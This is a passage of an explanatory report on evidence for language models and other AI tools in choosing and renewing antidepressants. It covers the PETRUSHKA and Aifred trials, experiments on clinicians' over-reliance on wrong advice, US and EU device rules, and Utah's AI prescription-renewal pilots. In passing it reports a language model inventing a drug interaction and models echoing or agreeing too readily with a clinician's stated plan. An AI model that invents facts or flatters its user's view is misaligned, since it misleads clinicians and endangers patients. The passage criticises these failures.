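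Even that finding has more than one possible explanation. The tool group mostly received mirtazapine (29%), escitalopram (28%) or vortioxetine (24%), while 52% of the usual-care group received sertraline. Perhaps matching drugs to individuals kept people on treatment, or perhaps those three drugs suit most people better than sertraline does. In the second case, a simple rule to start with one of the three might work as well as the tool.

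Asking patients about their preferences may also have an effect. In ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation*, Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, explains that the trial was not designed to separate the effect of personalised drug choice from that of discussing preferences. The team is designing a double-blind study to do so. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist Gregory Simon supports using patients' preferences anyway, because doing so adds little cost or delay.

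Both Simon and the trial team suggest that the tool is less useful to psychiatrists than to primary care doctors, because psychiatrists know more about the available drugs. In primary care, 36 of 226 patients with the tool stopped their drug, against 66 of 234 without it. Subtracting these from the trial's totals leaves 33 patients treated by psychiatrists. Of these, 5 of the 15 with the tool stopped their drug, against 3 of the 18 without it, but the groups are too small to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists.

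### Why these results don't transfer to language models

Neither PETRUSHKA nor the Aifred system used a language model to choose drugs. But the University of Oxford's *Digital tool personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) describes PETRUSHKA as using AI, and Aifred uses a neural network, so a hospital manager could easily read the two trials as evidence for AI advice in general.

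Both systems choose from a fixed list of drugs and estimate outcomes from data on patients who took them. They can rank drugs badly, but they can't invent a drug interaction, as GPT-4 did for Perlis's patients, or change their advice because a doctor phrased the question differently. A language model can use details that these systems have no field for, which might make its advice better, but trials of these systems don't test that.

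Both trials excluded people with bipolar disorder. PETRUSHKA is not for treatment-resistant depression and doesn't recommend adding a second drug, and Aifred's network couldn't adjust its predictions after a treatment had failed. So even for these two systems, the trials provide little evidence about the harder next-step decisions on which researchers have tested language models. In ConsultantLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Persistence MDD*, Cipriani warns against automatically trusting any tool for people unlike those whose data were used to build it.

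The best argument that PETRUSHKA's results would partly apply to language models is that the conversation itself may help patients. If patients stay on a drug because someone asked what they wanted to avoid, a language model could ask too, perhaps in more depth than a form allows. Designers could also have a language model collect the preferences and leave the ranking to PETRUSHKA's formulas. Either version would still need its own trial, because a model that misinterpreted a patient's answers would base the ranking on the wrong preferences.

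### Trials that do use a language model

As of December 2026, no trial appears to have tested whether patients recover more often when a language model helps choose their antidepressant. The closest registered study, NCT07105397 at George Mason University, tests the conversational system that Alemi and colleagues are building. Its language model only takes the patient's history, and the drug advice comes from regression models based on insurance claims for about 3.7 million patients.

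Those claims don't record whether patients recovered, so the models predict whether someone will keep taking a drug for ten weeks, with AUCs from 0.69 to 0.79. Patients whose clinicians happened to prescribe what the system would have advised were 17.5% more likely to benefit. The comparison was not randomised, so those clinicians may have been better in other ways, or their patients may have been easier to treat.

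The registered trial plans to enrol 130 people with moderate to severe depression, according to the copy of its registry record on Syfrah (2025), a trial-listing site. Each will experience both the AI interview and usual care, in random order, and answer questionnaires for four months. Human monitors will follow the conversations live and can step in if someone seems at risk of self-harm. The main outcome is how much empathy patients perceive. The secondary outcomes are how well the communication adapts to the patient and whether patients follow the recommendations. Depression scores are not among the listed outcomes, so the trial won't settle whether following the advice helps.

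The trial was due to start on 15 April 2026, but its record, last updated that month, still listed it as not yet recruiting. The main results are due after April 2028. BiotechHunter's *Evaluating Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Depression Management* lists a different version of the trial, so the design has changed at least once. That version compares the AI interview with a multiple-choice questionnaire. Both methods lead to drug advice from the same statistical models, so a difference between the groups would show the effect of the conversation.

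Other studies use language models to support patients directly rather than to advise prescribers. UC Irvine lists a trial for people with depression or generalised anxiety disorder who are already seeing a therapist. Veeva's *Therapy and Tech Study*, which appears to describe the same trial, gives a planned size of 204 participants. Half will add a chatbot such as ChatGPT to their therapy, and the rest will continue therapy as usual. Veeva lists the trial as double-blind, but participants will know whether they are using a chatbot, so their ratings could be biased in the same way as PETRUSHKA's. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, 2026) reports a pilot of a chatbot for depression and anxiety by the American company Spring Health. A pilot can show that a larger trial is feasible, but not that the chatbot relieves depression.

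A trial of drug choice would have to be several times larger than the one at George Mason. For two equal groups with remission rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] ÷ (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

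If 36% of patients recover under usual care, as in Park's study, and a language model raised that to 46%, a trial would need about 375 patients in each group, or 750 in total, to detect the difference. It would need more to allow for dropouts, and more again if it randomised clinicians, as AID-ME did.

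## How clinicians act on a wrong recommendation

Clinicians in the AID-ME trial could prescribe whatever they chose, and most clinical AI depends on the same safeguard. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Their review protects patients only if they can tell good advice from bad. They can follow bad advice (over-reliance) or ignore advice that would have helped (under-reliance).

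### Simulated advice on antidepressants

The most direct evidence on depression comes from a study by Jacobs and colleagues, in which 220 prescribers each chose a drug in 17 online scenarios. Five scenarios gave no advice, and the other 12 listed five drugs with the recommended one at the top, along with invented predictions of how likely the patient was to stay on each.

The researchers chose the recommendations themselves instead of using a real system. In eight scenarios they recommended the specialists' top choice, and in four they recommended a drug the specialists had rated worst, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. They labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so participants could not learn how much to trust any one model.

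The explanation also varied between scenarios. The scores below range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), with 0.5 meaning fair. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice.

| Explanation | What the clinician saw | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The recommendation only | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | A statement that the advice came from the patient's diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
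| Patient features | Four details from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | Rules such as favouring a sedating drug for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| **All scenarios with advice** | | **0.384** | **0.299** |

Correct advice did not significantly raise the score above 0.357, but wrong advice made clinicians' choices significantly worse. The lowest score, 0.262, came from wrong advice with a short list of patient features. Such a list can seem to justify a drug even when it omits the fact that makes the drug dangerous. However, the four kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that a feature list is worse than no explanation.

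On five-point scales, the clinicians rated wrong advice almost as useful as right advice (3.40 versus 3.52), and they were almost equally confident in their own choices with both.

Always taking the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, because eight of the 12 recommendations were worth 1 and the rest 0. The clinicians averaged only 0.356 with advice, about the same as without it. They gained little from correct advice because they often ignored it. When the advice was correct, all five listed drugs were reasonable, so any choice from the list should have scored at least 0.5. The clinicians averaged 0.384 in these cases, so at least 23% of their choices must have scored 0 and come from outside the list.

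A rough calculation suggests how many choices the advice changed. Suppose a share *f* of clinicians gave up their own choice, worth 0.357 on average, for the recommended drug:

- right advice: 0.357 + *f*(1 − 0.357) = 0.384, so *f* is about 4%
- wrong advice: 0.357(1 − *f*) = 0.299, so *f* is about 16%

These estimates are imprecise, and the clinicians who took the advice may not have been typical. But even modest over-reliance cancelled the small benefit of correct advice.

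Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. Clinicians who reported more familiarity were also less accurate, so healthy scepticism may not explain the difference. They were more confident and, surprisingly, rated the advice as more useful. Careless answering could produce this pattern, because someone who picks the top of every scale will seem knowledgeable, confident and impressed while choosing drugs almost at random. The researchers recruited participants through social media and gave each a $20 gift card, so some may have rushed.

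The experiment can't show how clinicians would respond to a language model. The advice in the experiment was a drug name, a few numbers and at most a short explanation. A language model writes fluent reasons specific to the patient, and a doctor can ask it why it rejected bupropion. That might make a bad recommendation more convincing, or it might expose the mistake. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, calls it plausible that fluent text makes over-reliance worse, but found no study that directly tested this.

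### Advice to treat and advice to hold back

*Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (Ryan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied 420 American primary care doctors. Each doctor read about a patient and decided whether to prescribe an SSRI or, in another version, whether to refer the patient for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The doctor then saw a recommendation from an imaginary AI tool and decided again.

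| Doctor's first judgement | AI's advice | Doctors who changed their decision |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable for treatment | Treat | 66.7% |
| Unsuitable for treatment | Don't treat | 18.2% |
| Suitable for treatment | Don't treat | 21.6% |
| Suitable for treatment | Treat | 4.5% |

Some doctors changed their minds even when the AI agreed with them. About 48 more in every 100 did so when it contradicted them by recommending treatment, but only 17 more when it contradicted them by advising against treatment. If this holds in practice, doctors will be less likely to overrule a system that recommends treatment too readily than one that is too cautious.

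However, the paper's odds ratios and confidence intervals imply that the 66.7% represents only 20 of 30 doctors, which gives a 95% interval of about 49% to 81%. About 85% of all the doctors had judged the patient suitable, so those 30 held a minority view and may have been unsure of it. There was also no right answer, so changing their minds was not necessarily a mistake.

Only eight of the 30 said they would have decided differently without the AI, so a hospital that asks its doctors whether the software influences them will probably underestimate its effect. The hospital needs to record their decisions before and after they see the AI's advice.

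### Mistakes by language models

Experiments with language models have mostly tested diagnosis in other specialties. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six sets of suggestions.

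Doctors with the flawed suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. Their top diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap in correct top diagnoses on the altered cases was about 29 percentage points. Yet using ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of the doctors did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The training did not fully protect the doctors from flawed suggestions. The trial can't show whether the training helped, or whether flawed advice is worse than none, because every doctor had both the training and access to ChatGPT's suggestions.

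In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used errors that a model made on its own instead of planting them. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw the answers of a system called CORA, with passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted CORA's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but gave up their own correct answer in 35.4% of the cases where CORA was wrong.

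The effect of advice on accuracy depends on how often each situation arises:

gain = (doctor wrong, model right × share who adopt the advice) − (doctor right, model wrong × share who give up their answer)

For CORA, the expected gain is 23.2% × 64.3% − 6.5% × 35.4%, or 12.6 percentage points. The actual gain was 11.8 points, because a few doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one even though CORA had agreed with them. At the same adoption rates, advice would lower accuracy if cases where only the doctor was right were more than about 1.8 times as common as cases where only the model was right. The safe ratio could be lower for prescribing, because replacing a suitable drug with a contraindicated one usually does more harm than missing a slightly better option.

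Correct recommendations can make clinicians more likely to follow a later wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with simulated AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Jacobs and colleagues had prevented this kind of trust from developing, which may partly explain why wrong advice had a smaller effect in their experiment.

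Doctors also fail to use much of a language model's good advice. In a trial of 50 doctors reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, access to a model did not significantly improve their diagnoses. They scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

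Wu and colleagues found a clearer benefit with GPT-5.4. In their study, 101 generalist physicians wrote better plans with AI than with conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and left out many of its appropriate suggestions. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than the ones they submitted and higher than GPT-5.4's own. In depression care, a physician might leave out a suggestion to ask about past mania.

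There is less evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that checked whether doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments uncritically. A statistical classifier could not reliably tell notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. This is mild evidence against copying, but doctors may have ignored the chatbot, or its assessments may have resembled what they would have written anyway. The comparison also covered consultations in general, not only those where the chatbot was wrong.

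### Deciding before seeing the advice

One proposed remedy is to have clinicians commit to a decision before they see the software's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with the reverse, using 70 clinicians and a specially prompted version of GPT-4. In both cases, the system then displayed the clinician's diagnoses beside its own, marked where they disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

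Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion and 85% when they saw it first. The three-point difference could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a significant difference. Clinicians who decide first may be less likely to abandon a good judgement because of bad advice, but they can also be slower to accept good advice, which this model usually gave.

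Answering before seeing the AI's opinion did not prevent every harmful change. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12. The doctors in Ryan's and Chanda's studies also answered first, and many still deferred to the AI. To measure how much answering first protects clinicians, a study would need to plant errors and randomise whether the advice comes before or after the clinician's own answer. None of these studies did both.

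The order of answering also affected the AI's output. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician answered first, but only 3% when the AI did. A model given the doctor's plan to prescribe venlafaxine may simply recommend venlafaxine as well. Designers can avoid this by generating the model's answer before it receives the clinician's view and hiding that answer until the clinician has decided.

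Showing disagreements is promising but unproven, because every clinician who used the AI saw them. Everett and colleagues point out that ordinary GPT-4 gave no significant benefit in the earlier trial of 50 doctors, which used the same vignettes and scoring. However, the two trials involved different doctors, and the model may have changed between them.

### Giving reasons and citing sources

Explanations do not reliably protect doctors from wrong AI advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The form of a written explanation may matter more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to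 read the same 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4.

| GPT-4's answer | Cases GPT-4 got right | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Wrong diagnoses they followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with short reasons | 13 of 20 (top diagnosis) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points | 30% |

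Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning may have given the radiologists something to check, while a list of five may have looked complete and discouraged other ideas. But GPT-4 made only four to seven errors with each format, and not always on the same cases. In cases where the formats were either all correct or all wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

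The result is still a reason for caution about antidepressant advice, because Perlis and colleagues asked their guideline-prompted models for this kind of ranked list. A list is easier to justify for drugs than for diagnoses, since several drugs may suit a patient, but researchers should test how often prescribers accept a dangerous drug when it is ranked first.

When a system cites guideline passages, doctors can check its answer against them. In the CORA study, doctors who judged that at least one passage supported the system's answer were much more likely to follow it, whether or not the answer was right.

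| | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the second row contains only 48 decisions. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so doctors who were persuaded by the answer may have rated its sources more generously. The study hid the names of the sources, and doctors might defer even more in a clinic that displays the name of a national guideline.

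A passage can be genuine and relevant without justifying the recommendation. For example, a guideline may support lithium, but the patient may have poor kidney function. Chanda and colleagues propose evaluating systems that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject, and that require an explicit check before a doctor changes a decision.

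## Legal rules and prescription renewal by AI

American law also relies on clinicians being able to check what software recommends. Whether they can do so helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a decision-support tool. Utah is testing an arrangement that will eventually remove this safeguard by letting AI renew some prescriptions, including those for antidepressants, before a clinician has looked at them.

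### Medical-device rules in the United States

The legal definition of a medical device covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment, as quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. Because the definition depends on intended use, software that a company sells to hospitals for choosing antidepressants can be a device, while a general chatbot usually isn't, even if a doctor asks it which antidepressant to prescribe.

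In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software from this definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. It replaced the 2022 guidance in January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). A tool has to meet all four criteria:

| Criterion | What it means for a tool that suggests antidepressants |
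|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | It can read a case description but not a brain scan |
| It works with medical information | It can use the patient's history and a treatment guideline |
| It supports a health professional's decision | It can advise a psychiatrist |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice | It has to show why it suggests a drug, so that the psychiatrist need not rely mainly on the suggestion |

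Software that advises patients or carers is generally a medical device, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation. A language model that suggests mirtazapine could therefore be exempt when advising a psychiatrist but regulated when advising the patient.

The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet, because the model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer. Clinicians can check guideline passages, though these seem to have misled some doctors in the CORA study. The criterion, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes in full, concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do, so a tool could meet it even if busy clinicians rarely check anything.

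Covington also reports complaints that the 2022 guidance imposed limits with no basis in the statute. The 2026 version relaxes one of these limits. The FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. This will seldom help a tool that picks the next antidepressant, because several drugs are usually appropriate.

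On 6 November 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The agency asked the committee's outside experts to consider a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with major depressive disorder, first on prescription and then without one. The committee only advises, so the meeting did not approve a product or set binding rules. Five months later, the FDA had still not authorised any generative AI model, according to the Health Affairs Forefront article *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026).

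### Device classes in Europe

The European Union has no equivalent exemption for advice that a professional can check. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess the product before it goes on sale. A tool that recommends antidepressants could plausibly belong in one of the higher classes, because the wrong drug can provoke a seizure or set off mania.

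Verhees, Wiest and colleagues (2026) report in *Blocking the Reflection* that by January 2026, only one language-model system that gives advice about individual patients, Prof. Valmed, had medical device status in the EU. They knew of no language model in a medical device for mental health. Prof. Valmed's status doesn't show how well it would choose an antidepressant, so a psychiatric clinic would still have to test it.

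### State limits on AI therapy

American states license health professionals, and some have used that power to restrict AI therapy. A 2025 Illinois law bars therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients, but allows them to use it for administrative work. A Nevada law from the same year bars companies from presenting an AI system as a mental health care provider. Utah instead requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

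California has banned AI systems from implying that they are licensed health care providers (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026). Another bill, SB 903, would prohibit anyone from offering psychotherapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The board's *Bill Analysis* (2026), which covers the 7 April 2026 version, recommends supporting the bill if lawmakers amend it.

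States can also act without a new law. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued a chatbot company under the state's existing rules on who may practise medicine, according to Brown's *No AI Law No Problem*.

Most of these measures concern AI that patients use directly. Tools that give advice to prescribers raise fewer objections. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for states that want to regulate clinical AI, exempts AI advice to clinicians who remain responsible for the decision.

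### Legion's agreement with Utah

State and federal laws don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah has waived its own requirements for selected companies, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state calls this regulatory mitigation and stresses that it is not an endorsement.

The first company was Doctronic, whose pilot Utah announced in January 2026. Its AI may renew about 190 common medicines, including the antidepressants citalopram and bupropion. Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, signed a narrower agreement in mid-March. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) describes its terms:

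| | Legion's agreement |
|---|---|
| Drugs the AI may renew | Antidepressants such as sertraline, venlafaxine, bupropion and mirtazapine, and the anti-anxiety drugs buspirone and hydroxyzine |
| Drugs it may not renew | Controlled substances, benzodiazepines, sleeping pills, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate, and anything that needs a new blood test or heart tracing |
| Decisions it may not make | Diagnosing, starting a drug, changing a dose or switching drugs |
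| Reasons to involve a clinician | Signs of suicidality or mania, severe side effects, worsening symptoms, pregnancy, a mismatch in identity or prescription, or the patient's request |

As of 2 December 2026, Legion still planned to launch its pilot by the end of the year (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). The pilot therefore has no results yet, and it may have little time to produce them. Doctronic's 12-month period began when the parties signed. If Legion's did too, a launch at the end of December would leave less than three months unless Utah grants an extension.

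### One patient's request

An invented mechanic of 34 lives in a small Utah town. He has taken the same dose of sertraline for two years, feels well and has four tablets left. Under Legion's rules, his request would go like this:

1. The app tells him that he is dealing with AI, and he agrees to continue.
2. He verifies his identity and his prescription. He qualifies because he is in Utah, sertraline is on the list and he wants the same dose. He has also had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past 12 months, a condition reported in Health Tech World's *Startup cleared to use AI for prescribing psychiatric meds* (2026).
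3. He answers a few questions about how he is doing.
4. If his answers raise no concern, the AI approves the same drug at the same dose.
5. The pharmacist dispenses the tablets, or refers the case to a clinician if something looks wrong.

How much protection he gets depends on how many people have used the service before him. Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* sets out three stages of review:

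| His request | When a clinician reviews it | If the AI has missed a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The 100th | Before it reaches the pharmacy | The clinician can stop the renewal |
| The 700th | Afterwards | He may have the tablets before anyone notices |
| The 3,000th | Only if it falls in the monthly random sample | Probably nobody notices, unless he or the pharmacist raises a concern |

Suppose a patient renewing his prescription tells the AI that he feels wonderful and has slept three hours a night all week. This may be mania, so the AI has to send him to a clinician. But language models sometimes miss danger signs, and detecting this one depends on what the patient tells the AI. A patient who wants his tablets before the weekend has a reason to say that nothing has changed, and someone in early mania may not think anything is wrong.

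On its page, the state promises immediate review of risky cases, but TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that could mean three working days, and a request made on Friday evening might wait until Wednesday. That is far too slow for someone who is suicidal, so the app would also have to direct that person to emergency help at once. Even without an emergency, the mechanic could run out of sertraline while he waits and develop withdrawal symptoms.

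### The state's case

Utah argues that slow renewals harm patients. Most of its counties have a shortage of mental health providers, which leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate access to care, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Automating routine renewals would help people stay on their medication and give clinicians more time for difficult cases. It would benefit someone whose doctor has retired or whose next appointment is two months away. It does less for people who have never had a diagnosis or a prescription, since the AI cannot provide either.

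The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) on Doctronic cites an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 American deaths a year. That figure covers all medicines and every reason for missing them, including side effects, so it doesn't measure how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

The memorandum's better argument is that ordinary renewals often involve little scrutiny. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without closely checking each patient's recent results. Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. An AI that asks every patient about suicidal thoughts and mania might catch more problems than a doctor who approves renewals without asking. For many patients, the AI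 should therefore be compared with a hurried renewal rather than a full consultation.

### The objections

The chair of Utah's medical board told the Associated Press that the board learned of the Doctronic pilot from news reports (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). In the spring, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state that proceeding without consulting it might put citizens at risk, and recommended suspending the program immediately. State officials declined. In July, five AI specialists oversaw the program, and none was a doctor.

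Officials kept the pilot running but responded to some of the clinical concerns. The May memorandum proposes removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from Doctronic's list and adding checks for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. Legion's list contains none of these drugs, so the board's objection to the choice of drugs applies less strongly to Legion. The board's wider concern about side effects and interactions still applies.

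National groups have also objected. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

Eric Bressman, of the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that renewing a stable prescription is less risky than diagnosing a disease. But in Health Affairs Forefront, he criticizes Utah for giving software an authority that doctors earn through years of training, testing and supervised practice. He also objects that companies set their own benchmarks, persuade officials to accept them, and study performance only after launch. He would prefer a national licensing system for clinical AI, with tests for the ways these models fail, such as inventing facts or agreeing too readily with the user.

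Doctronic's evidence supports Bressman's point about testing. The proposal attached to Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders co-authored the study, and urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a long-term drug. The agreement also lists measures such as how often the AI agrees with physicians, but it sets no pass mark. Legion's agreement sets one, so Bressman's complaint about benchmarks applies less to that agreement.

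He also argues that Doctronic's software meets the FDA's definition of a device. Public Citizen, a consumer group, quotes a similar judgement from the New England Journal of Medicine. This argument seems right, because the exemption requires a professional who can review the advice, and a fully automated renewal has none. Doctronic's executives reply that their AI practises medicine, which states regulate. The FDA has said the matter is outside its remit, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and the Associated Press reports that the agency has signalled no plan to intervene. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with state approval, but it was still in committee when Bressman wrote in April.

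Responsibility for mistakes is another weak point. Both agreements leave patients free to sue, but Doctronic's public terms stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The May memorandum proposes deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Under Doctronic's agreement, the state won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI decided.

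Utah has since moved beyond renewals. In October 2026 it approved three more health pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One lets an AI from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The new pilots have outside evaluators, which partly meets the demand for independent evidence (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). A first antidepressant prescription would be a much bigger step than a first acne prescription, because someone has to diagnose the depression and rule out past mania.

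### What a renewal visit may catch

A renewal appointment gives the clinician a chance to notice things that the patient hasn't thought to report:

| What the clinician may find | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The patient is "fine" but still scores 12 on the PHQ-9 | The treatment has only partly worked and may need changing |
| Blood pressure has risen on venlafaxine | The patient may feel nothing until it causes damage |
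| An older patient on an SSRI has become unsteady and muddled | Sodium may be low |
| Another doctor has diagnosed bipolar disorder | An antidepressant may now be the wrong drug |
| The patient has been well for two years | It may be time to taper |

The AI's questions could uncover some of these, but it can't measure blood pressure, which Drug Topics (2026) notes a pharmacist can do. Legion's list excludes drugs that need new tests for safe renewal, but whether a test is needed also depends on the patient. For example, citalopram is on the list but is risky for someone with a long QT interval.

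A patient who no longer needs an antidepressant (last row) will pass every safety question and receive another supply. The AI can only renew or refer, and being well is not a reason to refer, so convenient renewals could keep people on a drug for years longer than necessary.

The May memorandum acknowledges that neither a single pharmacy-record check nor a single AI conversation reliably captures changes in, for example, mood stability. Yet it recommends only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full health record or book a free video appointment, and record the reason if they decline. It argues that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. That argument is weak for antidepressants, because the memorandum itself gives a new bipolar diagnosis in a patient taking an SSRI as an example of what a pharmacy record can miss.

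### What the monthly reports would need to contain

Legion must report monthly how many renewals the AI accepted and denied, how often clinicians agreed with it, and any complaints or adverse outcomes. To leave the first stage, Legion needs clinicians to agree with the AI on more than 98% of 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. The second stage requires more than 99% agreement on 1,000 requests, or at most nine disagreements.

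These thresholds are less strict than they sound, because most requests from stable patients should be easy to approve. If only four of the first 250 patients and nine of the next 1,000 should see a clinician, an AI that approved every request would pass both stages while missing all 13. The reports therefore also need to give the number of patients who should have seen a clinician and the share of them that the AI referred.

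Clinicians can also agree with the AI because they have the same incomplete information. If the mechanic doesn't mention his sleepless week, a reviewer who reads only his answers will approve the renewal too. To find such cases, independent clinicians would have to interview a random sample of approved patients without knowing what the AI had decided. The reports would need several other kinds of data as well:

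| Data | Reason |
|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, hospital stays, episodes of mania and deaths, taken from health records | The company may never hear about them. Doctronic has to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of |
| Numbers of patients as well as renewals, and how long each was followed | Twelve renewals for one healthy person say little about anyone else |
| Results by drug, age and reason for referral | A good average can hide a problem with, say, older people on citalopram |
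| Time from referral to speaking with a clinician, and days without tablets | Safe referrals can still leave people without treatment |
| The same outcomes for similar patients who renew in the usual way | Without them, nobody can tell whether the AI made things better or worse |
| Every change to the model or its prompt | Earlier results may not apply to a new version |

The monthly audits need to be large enough to find rare errors. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and two are unsafe. If clinicians check 5% of all renewals, the lowest rate in Doctronic's agreement, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the unsafe ones. Checking more renewals for patients at higher risk, such as those under 25 or with a past suicide attempt, would increase the chance of finding an error.

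Even perfect reports could not show within a year whether AI renewal makes the rarest and worst harms more common. If each of Legion's first 1,250 requests came from a different patient, one or two of those patients would attempt suicide within 90 days at the outpatient rate in the American hospital study (0.12%). Twice the normal risk would mean about three attempts, but that many could easily occur by chance. Detecting a doubling reliably would take roughly 20,000 patients in each of two groups. Missed warning signs and days without tablets are more common, so a pilot of this size could measure those first.
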